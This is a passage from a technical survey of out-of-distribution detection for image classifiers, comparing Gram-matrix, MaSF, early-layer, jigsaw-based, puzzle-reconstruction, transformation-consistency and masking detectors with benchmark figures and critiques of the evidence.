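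Near-OOD images were much harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the Gram detector had an FPR95 of 67.2% on the ResNet and 73.2% on the DenseNet. With the datasets swapped, its FPR95 was 87.9% and 89.5%. Maximum softmax probability did better on the DenseNet in both cases, with FPR95s of 59.4% and 81.6% in Haroush and colleagues' tests.

### How much the channel pairs contribute

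The diagonal of a Gram matrix pairs each channel only with itself. Its entries are permutation-invariant, so they say nothing about whether two channels fire together. Sastry and Oore compared detectors that used the diagonal, the remaining entries, or both. They also tried replacing the minimum and maximum with the mean and variance, so that the deviation became the squared distance from the class mean divided by the variance. Average FPR95 over the 24 combinations was:

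| Entries | Minimum and maximum | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Off-diagonal only | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| Both | 4.3% | 10.1% |

With the minimum and maximum, adding the channel pairs to the diagonal improved the average by only 0.3 percentage points. The pairs helped more with the mean and variance, but that version was worse overall. Sastry and Oore suggest that it did worse because the entries do not follow a normal distribution, so it also penalised ID images. Removing step 5's division, which scales the layers, worsened the best result from 4.3% to 9.6%.

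Higher orders improved detection in 24 of 28 cases, counting the near-OOD tests. The benefit levelled off as p grew. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, higher orders made detection worse, and Sastry and Oore had no explanation for this.

The formula may explain why higher orders usually help. As p grows, the largest response dominates the sum, so a diagonal entry approaches the square of the channel's maximum. At high orders, much of the Gram matrix therefore contains nearly the same information as the channel maxima that DAVIS uses ("Statistics taken from feature maps before averaging").

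### Max pooling instead of the Gram matrix

Haroush and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the Gram matrix with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each feature map. They compared this with row sums of the order-1 matrix, applying the same deviation function to both. The function used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training values instead of the original minimum and maximum.

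Average FPR95 over 18 combinations was 10.7% with the Gram matrix and 8.3% with max pooling. Without the deviation function, the Gram version had an FPR95 of 45.4%. Haroush and colleagues concluded that the method may owe its success less to the Gram matrix than to the deviation function, which checks many channels, in many layers, against the values normal for the predicted class.

Max pooling was better than the Gram matrix in 12 of the 18 combinations, but the Gram matrix was better by 5 to 14 points in all three tests of the ResNet trained on SVHN. The experiment also left out orders 2 to 10, and the full Gram detector, which includes them, had an average FPR95 of 5.1% on the same benchmark. However, the diagonal alone does nearly as well as the full matrix, so the advantage of the higher orders is only weak evidence that channel pairs matter.

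### A test across positions, channels and layers

Haroush and colleagues then built their own detector, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), which treats OOD detection as a statistical test. The p-value is the probability that an ID image of the predicted class would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It is unrelated to the order p of a Gram matrix.) MaSF combines evidence in three stages.

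First, it takes the maximum of each feature map and compares it with the maxima from training images of the same class. This gives one p-value per channel, which is small if the maximum is unusually high or low.

Second, it combines the channels of each layer with the Simes test. The test sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by m/i, and keeps the smallest result. For four channels with p-values 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the products are 0.04, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.8, so the layer's p-value is 0.04. One very unusual channel can make the whole layer look unusual, but the multiplication adjusts for the number of channels tested.

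Third, it combines the layers with Fisher's statistic:

T = −2 Σ_l log q_l

Here q_l is the result for layer l. Fisher's statistic T adds up moderate evidence from many layers. For example, three layers with values 0.04, 0.1 and 0.5 give T = 12.4, whereas three layers at 0.5 give 4.2. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so MaSF compares T with the values that ID images produce instead of using the standard formula for independent tests.

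On the same 18 combinations, MaSF's average FPR95 was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for the Gram detector. Using the mean of each map instead of the maximum raised MaSF's FPR95 to 8.9%, while using a random tenth of the channels gave 4.8%. On MobileNetV2, computing MaSF's statistics took 11.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 393.6 for the Gram statistics and 12.4 for the classifier itself. But MaSF uses no information about arrangement.

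Unlike the other detectors discussed so far, MaSF can guarantee a limit on its false-alarm rate if it is calibrated on ID images that the classifier did not train on. The guarantee is looser when the test uses only the predicted class, which may be wrong. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate could be as high as 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 9.75%. Testing every class, and flagging an image only if it is unusual for all of them, restores the 5% limit. The guarantee does not apply to the benchmark results above because the researchers calibrated on training images to match earlier work. Separate experiments with held-out images gave similar detection rates.

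### Which layer to read

Most detectors in the previous two sections use the last layers of the network. Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF on three of these layers, one at a time, and the best had an FPR95 of 35.3%, about ten times the figure for all layers. Sastry and Oore likewise found that the early blocks of their networks separated ID from OOD images better than the late ones.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) builds a detector from the output of one early layer. It averages the absolute values in each feature map and trains a one-class support vector machine on the results. The support vector machine learns a boundary around the training images without using any OOD examples. Like MaSF, the detector ignores how values are arranged within each map.

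They trained one such model for every layer and chose the layer whose model best separated ID images from a chosen OOD collection. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, this was the second convolutional layer with CIFAR-10 and the first pooling layer with CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-44, it was the thirteenth residual layer with CIFAR-10 and the ninth with CIFAR-100, which are closer to the middle of the network than the term "early" suggests.

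The chosen layer worked well on far-OOD images. On the ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 7.93% on TinyImageNet and 4.44% on SVHN, compared with 36.15% and 21.17% for maximum softmax probability. The VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 did worse, with an FPR95 of 51.87% on TinyImageNet. The researchers had also used TinyImageNet to choose the layers for these networks, which could have made the results look too good. When they chose the layer for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 using four different OOD collections, they got the thirteenth layer each time, but none of the collections was near-OOD. The section "Shuffling, cropping and masking the image" describes how to choose the layer with jigsaw images instead.

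Later layers seem to be more useful for detecting near-OOD images. Haroush and colleagues varied the weight of the final layer in MaSF and tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with images from CIFAR-100. Raising the weight from 5% to 25% lowered FPR95 from 76.3% to 59.1%, about the same as maximum softmax probability. Over the 18 easier combinations, the same change raised average FPR95 from 3.3% to 5.8%. Haroush and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to basic features common to many images, while the final layers respond to features specific to particular classes. An unfamiliar kind of animal can have ordinary fur and edges, so it may produce normal activations in early layers.

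### Gram scores in recent comparisons

These methods are now five to seven years old, but the Gram detector still appears in comparisons, with very different results. It does best in Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, a dataset of small objects photographed against a blue background as they fall through an industrial sorting machine. The researchers trained classifiers on various foods and compared 22 post-hoc detectors. The Gram detector ranked first for every kind of OOD image. The table gives FPR95 averaged over a ResNet-18 and a small transformer:

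| OOD images | Gram | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Near: other foods | 35.74% | 43.75% |
| Far: non-food objects | 19.75% | 31.44% |
| Extreme: public photograph collections | 0.00% | 0.81% |
| Synthetic: camera faults, data corruption and similar | 0.44% | 13.07% |

It did better on the ResNet than on the transformer, but was among the top detectors on both. However, on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise almond products, it wrongly accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

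The Gram detector ranks much lower in Guglielmo and Masana's *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Their supplementary tests count corrupted and otherwise altered images of known classes as ID, which puts any detector that reacts to such changes at a disadvantage. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Gram detector had an average FPR95 of 78.70%, ranking 19th of 22 entries, while the best, ASH, had 56.54%. Even on textures, it had an FPR95 of 64.65%, compared with 33.64% for ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far features depart from the main directions of variation in the training data.

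On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the Gram detector had the fifth-best average AUROC of 23 entries but only the 20th-best FPR95. It had the highest AUROC on both of that subset's near-OOD collections, at 59.12% and 63.35%. Those figures are low, but they suggest that Gram scores can be useful on near-OOD images as well as far-OOD ones.

Nearest neighbours also beat the Gram detector in tests on visual artefacts in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026). The Gram detector's AUROC ranged from 55% to 68% over four conditions, compared with 62% to 84% for nearest neighbours.

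Krumpl and colleagues attribute the reversal between their dataset and ImageNet to the images. Uniform lighting and backgrounds make the features of each class more consistent, which favours detectors that use features directly. The Gram detector is probably especially sensitive to this consistency because it uses minimum and maximum values. Photographs of one ImageNet class vary so much in background, viewpoint and lighting that the ranges the detector stores are likely to be wide, and an unfamiliar image can fall inside most of them.

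## Shuffling, cropping and masking the image

Detectors can also test spatial structure by changing the layout of the image itself. Some methods cut training images into pieces and shuffle the pieces to give the network examples of what an unfamiliar image might look like. Others train a model to put the pieces back in order. Still others alter the test image and measure how much the classifier's response changes.

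These methods assume that a network's response depends on how the parts of an image fit together, which is only partly true of ordinary convolutional classifiers.

### What shuffling does to an ordinary classifier

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut test photographs into a grid of patches, shuffled the patches and gave the result to a ResNet-18. They counted only photographs that the network had classified correctly before the shuffle. The table gives the share that it still classified correctly afterwards, for two collections of photographs:

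| Grid | Caltech-256, ordinary training | Caltech-256, adversarial training | Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training | Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 84.76% | 58.13% | 66.73% | 41.08% |
| 4 × 4 | 51.50% | 20.14% | 24.87% | 16.05% |
| 8 × 8 | 10.84% | 7.70% | 4.48% | 6.83% |

Adversarial training adds a small perturbation, chosen to mislead the network, to each training image. Zhang and Zhu found that it makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which fits the larger drop in these networks' accuracy on images shuffled in 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 grids. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on intact photographs, so the researchers included as a control an ordinary network that was undertrained and had similar accuracy. On Caltech-256 images shuffled in a 2 × 2 grid, the control kept 75.59% of its correct labels, compared with 58.13% for the adversarially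 trained network.

The 84.76% figure suggests that the ordinary network can usually classify an image with its four quarters out of order. The network may still use shape, because a quarter of a photograph can contain a whole head or wheel. With sixteen patches, each 56 pixels wide, its accuracy on Caltech-256 falls by about half. Some of that loss may come from the seams between patches, which add straight edges that were not in the original photograph.

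A network can label a shuffled image correctly but with low confidence, and there is less evidence on confidence than on accuracy. Zhang and Zhu show confidence for only one picture, a cake, which the ordinary network still labelled with high confidence after shuffling. In *Exploring using jigsaw puzzles for out-of-distribution detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024) plotted a vision transformer's confidence on images cut into nine pieces and shuffled. With ordinary training, its confidence on these images was relatively high.

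A stable prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network has used an object's overall shape, since texture and small parts may be enough to produce it. It also shows that a jigsaw does not automatically look unfamiliar to a classifier. Yu and colleagues train on jigsaws to make them look unfamiliar.

### Jigsaws as stand-ins for unfamiliar images

Networks can learn to give low confidence to unfamiliar images if they are trained on examples of them. Yu and colleagues make substitutes for these examples by cutting each training image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling keeps the colours, textures and background of the original but breaks up the object.

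The network trains on intact images and jigsaws together, with the loss:

L = −E[log p_y] + λ E[‖v‖²]

The first term is the usual classification loss, where p_y is the probability of the correct class for an intact image. The second is the squared length of the logit vector v, averaged over the jigsaws. The researchers set its weight λ to 1. This second term is smallest when all the logits are zero, and softmax then gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, a perfectly rejected jigsaw would get 10% for each.

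No shuffling takes place at test time. The detector computes the score from the logits of the intact test image:

S(x) = ‖ReLU(v − α)‖²

The constant α is the second-highest logit, averaged over all training images. Subtracting α from each logit and setting negative results to zero removes logits too small to support a confident prediction. Suppose α is 2, a familiar image has logits of 8, 1 and −1, and an unfamiliar one has 4, 3 and −5. The squared logits sum to 66 and 50, which are close because the −5 contributes 25 to the second sum. After subtracting α and setting negative results to zero, the sums are 36 and 5.

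This method retrains the classifier, so it isn't post-hoc, but it adds no second model. The score contains no information about spatial layout beyond what the logits reflect, so any sensitivity to layout must come from training.

Yu and colleagues ran their main tests on a small vision transformer, which they took from ImageNet training and then trained further on CIFAR. The table gives FPR95. The first two columns are averages over six OOD collections, mostly scenes, textures and house numbers, and the last is a near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 as the OOD images:

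| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with maximum softmax probability | 24.32% | 63.08% | 36.24% |
| VOS (artificial feature vectors as outliers) | 9.34% | 35.48% | 25.77% |
| CnC (mixed and heavily corrupted images as outliers) | 2.67% | 13.91% | 45.62% |
| Jigsaws | 0.98% | 9.10% | 19.39% |

The paper's text gives the reduction relative to CnC on CIFAR-100 as 25.52%, but the table entries work out to 34.6%. The near-OOD column is the most informative, because jigsaws nearly halve the baseline's error rate there, while CnC's corrupted images increase it. CnC did better than jigsaws on house numbers, where its FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the training set was 2.65%, compared with 20.95% for jigsaws. Yu and colleagues attribute this to blur, which is common in both the house-number photographs and CnC's training images.

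The gains are smaller on datasets with larger images and more classes. For a somewhat larger transformer trained on ImageNet, jigsaws lowered average FPR95 from 68.59% to 49.91%, only slightly below the 51.03% for VOS. Classification accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR, from 97.37% to 97.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.35% to 87.19% on CIFAR-100.

Most of the improvement comes from training on jigsaws, and little from the new score. On CIFAR-10, this training improved the result with maximum softmax probability from 24.31% to 3.19%. On the same network, the energy score reached 1.40% and the new score 0.98%.

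### How large the pieces should be

Yu and colleagues repeated the training with six grid sizes. These are the average FPR95s:

| Grid | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1.76% | 17.93% |
| 3 × 3 | 0.98% | 9.10% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.97% | 9.76% |
| 5 × 5 | 1.12% | 9.73% |
| 7 × 7 | 1.23% | 18.24% |
| 9 × 9 | 2.50% | 21.67% |

Cutting an image into four pieces sometimes leaves the object intact, so the network learns to reject pictures that still show a recognisable member of a known class. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 86.45% with this grid. The researchers suspect that with many small pieces, the network can recognise a shuffled image from its seams without learning how the parts should fit together.

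Seams could also help the network at 3 × 3. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the OOD test images have no seams and the network still rejects them far more often than before. But the experiment doesn't show that the network learned spatial relationships. It may have learned to require more evidence of any kind before producing a large logit. A control that damaged the training images equally without moving anything would help distinguish these explanations. CnC is the closest to such a control, but it differs in its loss and score as well as its images.

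Yu and colleagues test convolutional networks only briefly. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, jigsaws lowered FPR95 from 38.35% to 14.47%. CnC had a worse FPR95, at 20.66%, but a better AUROC, at 95.85% against 92.94% for jigsaws. They suggest that the advantage over CnC is less clear here because convolutional networks cannot relate distant patches as transformers do. That explanation seems too strong, because jigsaws removed more than half of the ResNet's false positives and values deep in a convolutional network depend on large parts of the image.

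### Choosing a layer with jigsaws

Designers can also use jigsaws to choose which layer a post-hoc detector reads. Abdelzad and colleagues chose their early layer using real OOD images, but a designer may not have any. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023), an earlier paper from the jigsaw researchers' group, uses shuffled training images instead.

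The FeatureNorm detector measures the norm of the feature maps produced by one block (a group of consecutive layers) of the network. The norm of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so the map (4, 0, 0, 0) has norm 4 and (1, 1, 1, 1) has norm 2. Familiar images tend to have higher norms. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the features that intermediate layers use to tell the known classes apart.

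To choose the block, *Block Selection Method* computes a ratio for each one:

NormRatio = FeatureNorm of training images / FeatureNorm of their 3 × 3 jigsaws

The detector uses the block with the highest ratio, which responds much more strongly to intact images than to shuffled ones. The reasoning is that shuffled images resemble the hardest images to detect, those with unfamiliar content but familiar style. In the convolutional networks tested, which included ResNet-18, WideResNet-28 and VGG-11, the next-to-last block separated ID from OOD images better than the last. The paper reports that FeatureNorm lowered FPR95 by up to 52.77% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and up to 48.53% on ImageNet, compared with other detectors.

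Spatial arrangement affects only the choice of block here. The norm is permutation-invariant, so the finished detector responds to how strong and concentrated the activity is, much like the channel statistics in DAVIS.

*EOOD* (2025) chooses a block in a similar way, using jigsaws and a ratio based on entropy. For a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio was highest in the tenth block, which also detected real OOD images best. The same was true of the twelfth block of a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was highest in the tenth block whether the grid was 2 × 2, 3 × 3 or 4 × 4. Piece size probably matters less here than in jigsaw training because the jigsaws are used only to rank the blocks, not to train the classifier.

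FeatureNorm has not worked reliably on medical images. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs of skin lesions. Its AUROC was between 23% and 39% on four OOD collections, so the unfamiliar images usually had higher norms than the familiar ones. On a ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs, its AUROC was between 80% and 96%. The comparison doesn't show whether the choice of block or the norm itself caused the poor results on the ResNet-50.

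### Learning to undo a shuffle

A network that has learned to reassemble one kind of picture should do badly on others. Puzzle-AE, which Salehi, Eftekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Puzzle-AE*, introduced, turns this into a detector. It does not use a classifier at all. It trains a separate convolutional network, a U-Net, on images of a single normal class, and treats everything else as an anomaly. (A U-Net compresses an image and rebuilds it, with side connections that carry fine detail past the compression.)

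Plain reconstruction is too easy for a U-Net, which can learn to copy its input whatever the image shows. Salehi and colleagues therefore cut each image into four quarters and rearrange them in one of the 23 possible orders other than the original. During training, they also remove the colour from one random quarter, or blacken it if the image is greyscale. The network must output the original image.

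The U-Net could still use a shortcut, matching edges or average brightness across the cuts. To make this harder, the researchers add a small amount of adversarial noise to the shuffled image. They also train a second network to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the U-Net towards sharper output.

At test time, the detector applies each permutation f_i to the image and lets the U-Net U solve the puzzle. Some puzzles are harder than others, so the detector divides each error by e_i, the average error on normal validation images for the same permutation. With the sign reversed so that familiar images score higher, the version that averages over all K permutations is:

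S(x) = −(1/K) Σ_i ‖U(f_i(x)) − x‖ / e_i

Suppose there are only two permutations, with average errors of 2 and 8 on normal images. A test image with errors of 3 and 8 has a raw average of 5.5, only 10% above the normal 5. Normalisation divides each error by the normal average for that permutation, giving 1.5 and 1, which average 1.25, or 25% above normal. Without this step, the hard permutations would dominate the average and hide an unusual result on an easy one.

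Salehi and colleagues sometimes used the largest or smallest normalised error instead of the average. They found that the largest worked better on simple images and the average or smallest worked better on complex ones, but they had no rule for choosing. In textures such as carpet, all four quarters look alike and most puzzles have no clear solution, so for these the researchers used only the six permutations that swap exactly two quarters.

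### Results of puzzle solving

The main rival was GeoTrans, an earlier method that trains a network to recognise which of 72 geometric changes somebody has made to an image. Salehi and colleagues compared their AUROCs on photographs and on industrial and medical images:

| Normal images | Anomalies | Puzzle-AE | GeoTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | The other nine classes | 72.47% | 82.30% |
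| Industrial products and materials (MVTec AD) | Defects | 77.63% | 67.06% |
| Head CT scans | Bleeding | 86.43% | 44.70% |
| Brain MRI scans | Tumours | 96.34% | 82.07% |

Only the CIFAR-10 row tests novel classes, and GeoTrans was clearly better there. The anomalies in the other rows are local changes to a familiar kind of object, which gives an advantage to a detector that compares pixels. The medical results use only ten normal test images for each type of scan. GeoTrans's 44.70% on head scans also looks too low, because another table in the paper shows its AUROC on these scans varying between 53.68% and 81.23% during training.

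Puzzle-AE had trouble telling similar classes apart. A model trained on cars also reconstructed trucks and ships well, because they share many parts with cars. With cats as the normal class, AUROC was 54.88%, not much better than chance.

The paper's ablations only partly isolate the value of shuffling. On CIFAR-10, puzzles alone gave an AUROC of 69.26%, removing colour from a quarter raised it to 71.82%, and adding the second network raised it further to 72.47%. The table has no result for the same U-Net without puzzles. On the industrial images, replacing the puzzle with a rotation that the U-Net had to undo gave 76.49%, only about one point less than the puzzle. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, a nine-piece puzzle scored 93.00% and a four-piece puzzle scored 92.26%.

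### Recognising a spatial change

GeoTrans belongs to an older line of work in which the network identifies how an image was changed but does not have to undo the change. In the simplest version, the network is given an image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the rotation. To do this, it has to learn how objects normally look upright, such as that a horse's legs are below its body, so it should make more mistakes on kinds of objects that were not in its training data. The task is ambiguous for round objects and many textures because their appearance does not reveal their orientation.

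Jézéquel, Vu and colleagues trace how the idea developed in *Efficient Anomaly Detection Using Self-Supervised Multi-Cue Tasks* (2021). GeoTrans combined rotations, reflections and shifts. A later method, MHRot, predicted the rotation, horizontal shift and vertical shift separately, for 36 combinations. CSI (2020) combined rotation prediction with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to other images. CSI treated a rotated copy as a different image.

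Jézéquel and colleagues returned to jigsaw puzzles. Earlier networks had to identify the permutation of the pieces, and nine pieces have 362,880 possible permutations. Their network instead predicts the original position of each piece separately. This requires only 9 × 9 = 81 outputs and allows partial credit when the network misplaces only a few pieces.

### Measuring the response to a small change

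The remaining detectors keep the ordinary classifier and alter the test image. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) expected a harmless change to the image to affect a correct prediction less than a wrong one. They made five copies of each image: one flipped left to right, one blurred horizontally, one in greyscale, one with higher contrast and one with adjusted brightness (gamma). Only the flip moves the contents of the image. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, and the other three treat each pixel separately.

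The simplest version of their detector computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after one change to the image. This divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. A stronger version gives the highest logits of the original and its altered copies to a small second network, which learns to recognise unreliable predictions.

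The main task was to find images of known classes that the classifier had mislabelled. The table gives AUROC on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Maximum softmax probability scored 80.7%.

| Copy used | Divergence alone | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.3% |
| Flip | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| Blur | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Gamma | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Greyscale | 70.8% | 82.2% |
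| All five | – | 84.6% |

Flipping the image helped most, adding 2.1 points to the second network's result, but each of the other copies also added about one point. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using the classifier's responses to more than one version of the image, whether or not the layout changes.

To test detection of novel classes, Bahat and Shakhnarovich left two of the ten STL-10 classes out of the classifier's training. The second network also has to be trained on unfamiliar objects, so they trained 28 more classifiers, each without two of the eight known classes, and used the omitted classes as the unfamiliar examples. Averaged over ten choices of novel classes, AUROC was 71.5% for maximum softmax probability, 71.6% for the second network without altered copies and 76.2% with them.

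This result is weaker evidence about novel classes than it seems. The classifiers were small convolutional networks that labelled only about 57% of known images correctly, and the researchers counted every misclassified known image as novel. A good part of the gain could come from detecting these ordinary mistakes.

### A flip and a crop in TriScore

TriScore is a post-hoc detector that uses the same idea without training a second network. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compare the original image with two altered copies: a left-to-right flip and a central crop that keeps 90% of the width and height, enlarged to the original size. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities p and q with their average m:

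JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The consistency score, with its sign reversed to match the other formulas, is:

S(x) = −½ [ JS(p, p_flip) + JS(p, p_crop) ]

If a two-class classifier gives probabilities of 90% and 10% before the flip and 60% and 40% after it, the divergence is about 0.063. The predicted label doesn't change, so a detector that only compared labels would miss the difference. Averaged over four ImageNet networks, this label check had an AUROC of 63.28% on novel classes, compared with 78.66% for the divergence.

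TriScore combines this score with two others. One is the energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit. The other estimates the smallest change in the late features that would erase the top class's lead, averaged over the original, the flip and the crop. TriScore uses ID images to put all three on a common scale, and gives more weight to whichever score is most unusual for a given image.

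The table shows AUROC for several combinations, averaged over two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers. The adversarial images are ImageNet photographs with perturbations designed to make the classifier err, so they show known classes. (Gursoy and Mansard also report a false positive rate, but it counts the ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, the reverse of FPR95.)

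| Scores combined | Novel classes | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.8% | 61.0% |
| Energy and consistency | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| Energy and boundary distance | 81.9% | 64.0% |
| All three, equal weights | 82.9% | 61.9% |
| All three, TriScore's weights | 82.7% | 65.8% |

Adding the consistency score improves detection of novel classes by a percentage point or less. On adversarial images, adding it to the other two scores with equal weights lowers the result from 64.0% to 61.9%, and it helps only with TriScore's adjustable weights. Small differences in this table are hard to trust because the paper's two ablation tables report different results for the same scores. For the consistency score alone on adversarial images, they report 61.16% and 55.4%. For boundary distance on novel classes, they report 84.50% and 76.8%.

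The crop contributes little. Without it, TriScore's AUROC on adversarial images fell from 62.14% to 61.32% on ResNet-50 but rose from 72.05% to 72.85% on RegNet and from 65.90% to 68.07% on Swin-T, a transformer. Changing the crop from 90% to 80% or 95% moved the results by one point at most.

On novel classes, TriScore averaged 82.67% overall, lower than seven of the fifteen other detectors, the best of which reached 87.12%. On adversarial images, it had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, though the values were only between 62% and 72%. Gursoy and Mansard note that flips and crops can change the meaning of digits, readable text and objects defined by their orientation, so an unstable prediction on such images can be reasonable.

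*What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) makes several corrupted copies of each test image and averages the classifier's confidence over the original and the copies. This average can hide variation between copies. An image with 70% confidence on each of two copies gets the same score as one with 95% on the first and 45% on the second, but measuring the divergence between the copies would tell the two images apart.

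### Hiding the evidence for the predicted class

Flips and mild crops should leave the evidence for a class intact. Chen and colleagues deliberately remove that evidence, so they expect the opposite result. The classifier's response should change a lot for a familiar image and very little for an unfamiliar one.

They locate the evidence with class activation maps, which give the strength of support for a class at each position. An ordinary classifier provides such a map only at the coarse resolution of its last layer. Chen and colleagues train a convolutional network with four exits, each a small classifier attached at a different depth, so that the earlier exits add finer maps. The detector then works as follows:

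1. Run the image x through the network and take the predicted class from the last exit.
2. At each exit, compute the map of support for that class.
3. Average the four maps into one map M, giving more weight to exits with higher logits.
4. Multiply the image by 1 − M, which darkens the positions that support the prediction.
5. Run the darkened image x′ through the network and compare its features v′ with the original features v.

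The score is the mean squared change over the d features:

S(x) = (1/d) Σ_i (v_i − v′_i)²

The method uses spatial arrangement, since M records where in the image the evidence is. It needs no separate model, but the classifier must be trained with the extra exits.

Chen and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions (ISIC19) and microscope images of tissue (PathMNIST). The OOD images were chest X-rays, head scans and natural scenes. With a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, their method had an FPR95 of 0.62% on one collection of chest X-rays and 13.71% on another, compared with 38.50% and 26.87% for CORES, the best earlier method on both. On natural scenes, its FPR95 was 17.11%, compared with 37.26% for the best earlier method. With the ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 2.90% and 13.41% on the two X-ray collections and 31.99% on natural scenes.

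These are easy far-OOD tests. X-rays and CT scans are grey, while skin and stained tissue are coloured, so a detector could do well without any information about layout. The paper doesn't test near-OOD cases, such as a skin disease that isn't among the training classes, which would be closer to what a clinic needs.

The choice of map made a large difference. Two other common ways of computing activation maps, Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, gave FPR95s of 46.28% and 26.83% on the first collection of X-rays, compared with 0.62%. The extra exits mattered much less. In the ablation on ResNet-50, the last exit alone reached 1.37% and all four together 0.30%, while the first exit alone had 56.10%. (The paper labels this table as skin lesions, but the figures for all four exits match its PathMNIST results.)

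The ablations do not include a mask in the wrong place. Maps can differ in how much of the image they darken as well as where, and darkening a bright image changes its pixels more than darkening a dim one. If a random mask that removed as much light gave a similar separation, the position of the evidence would be irrelevant. A related approach replaces the object with background instead of darkening it ("Scoring patches, object parts and backgrounds").

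### Cost per image

Altering the test image usually means running a network several times. The table counts one run for each version of the image:

| Method | Runs per test image | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw training | 1 | Retrain the classifier on images and jigsaws |
| FeatureNorm | 1 | Run training images and jigsaws through the classifier |
| Puzzle-AE | 23, or 6 for textures | Train a separate network |
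| GeoTrans | 72 | Train a separate network |
| MHRot | 36 | Train a separate network |
| Bahat and Shakhnarovich | 6 | Train a small network on the classifier's logits |
| TriScore | 3, plus 3 partial backward passes | Collect statistics from up to 5,000 ID images |
| Activation-map masking | 2 | Train a classifier with four exits |

A backward pass computes how the output would change if the features changed. In TriScore, it covers only the last part of the network. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, TriScore took 65.4 seconds in total, compared with 26.9 for the energy score and 380.4 for nearest neighbours. TriScore's consistency score needs no extra runs because the boundary score already uses the flip and the crop.

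Jigsaw training requires extra computation during training instead of at test time. For the small transformer on CIFAR-100, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 57.40 seconds instead of 28.90, and memory use rose from 6,710 to 11,366 megabytes. For a classifier that will process millions of images, this one-time addition will probably take less computation than even one extra run per image.

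## Predicting part of an image from its surroundings

A detector can also hide some of an image's pixels and predict them from the rest. A model trained only on ID images should predict the hidden pixels well in familiar images and badly in unfamiliar ones. An ordinary classifier outputs classes, not pixels, so most of these detectors add a second model that runs alongside the classifier or filters its inputs. Puzzle-AE also rebuilds images, but without hiding any of their pieces.

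### The likelihood of an image

PixelCNN++, a convolutional network, predicts an image pixel by pixel, from the upper left to the lower right. For each pixel x_i, it gives a probability to every possible value, based on the pixels before it. The product of the probabilities of the actual values is the likelihood of the image:

p(x) = Π_i p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

In a colour image, each pixel contributes three values. Because the product is extremely small, detectors use its logarithm, which turns it into a sum:

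S(x) = log p(x) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Models that estimate the likelihood of an image often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In theory, likelihood looks like an ideal OOD score because probabilities over all possible images must add up to one, so a model cannot assign a high likelihood to every image.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model trained on pictures of clothing receives a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. Of its 784 pixels, 700 are black background, and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The other 84 belong to the pen stroke, and the model gives each a probability of 0.01. The log-likelihood is 700 × log 0.9 + 84 × log 0.01 = −461. A picture of a shirt has 392 background pixels at 0.9 and 392 fabric pixels at 0.1, for a log-likelihood of −944. The digit scores much higher because most of its pixels are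 easy to predict, even though the model gives each stroke pixel a tenth of the probability it gives each fabric pixel.

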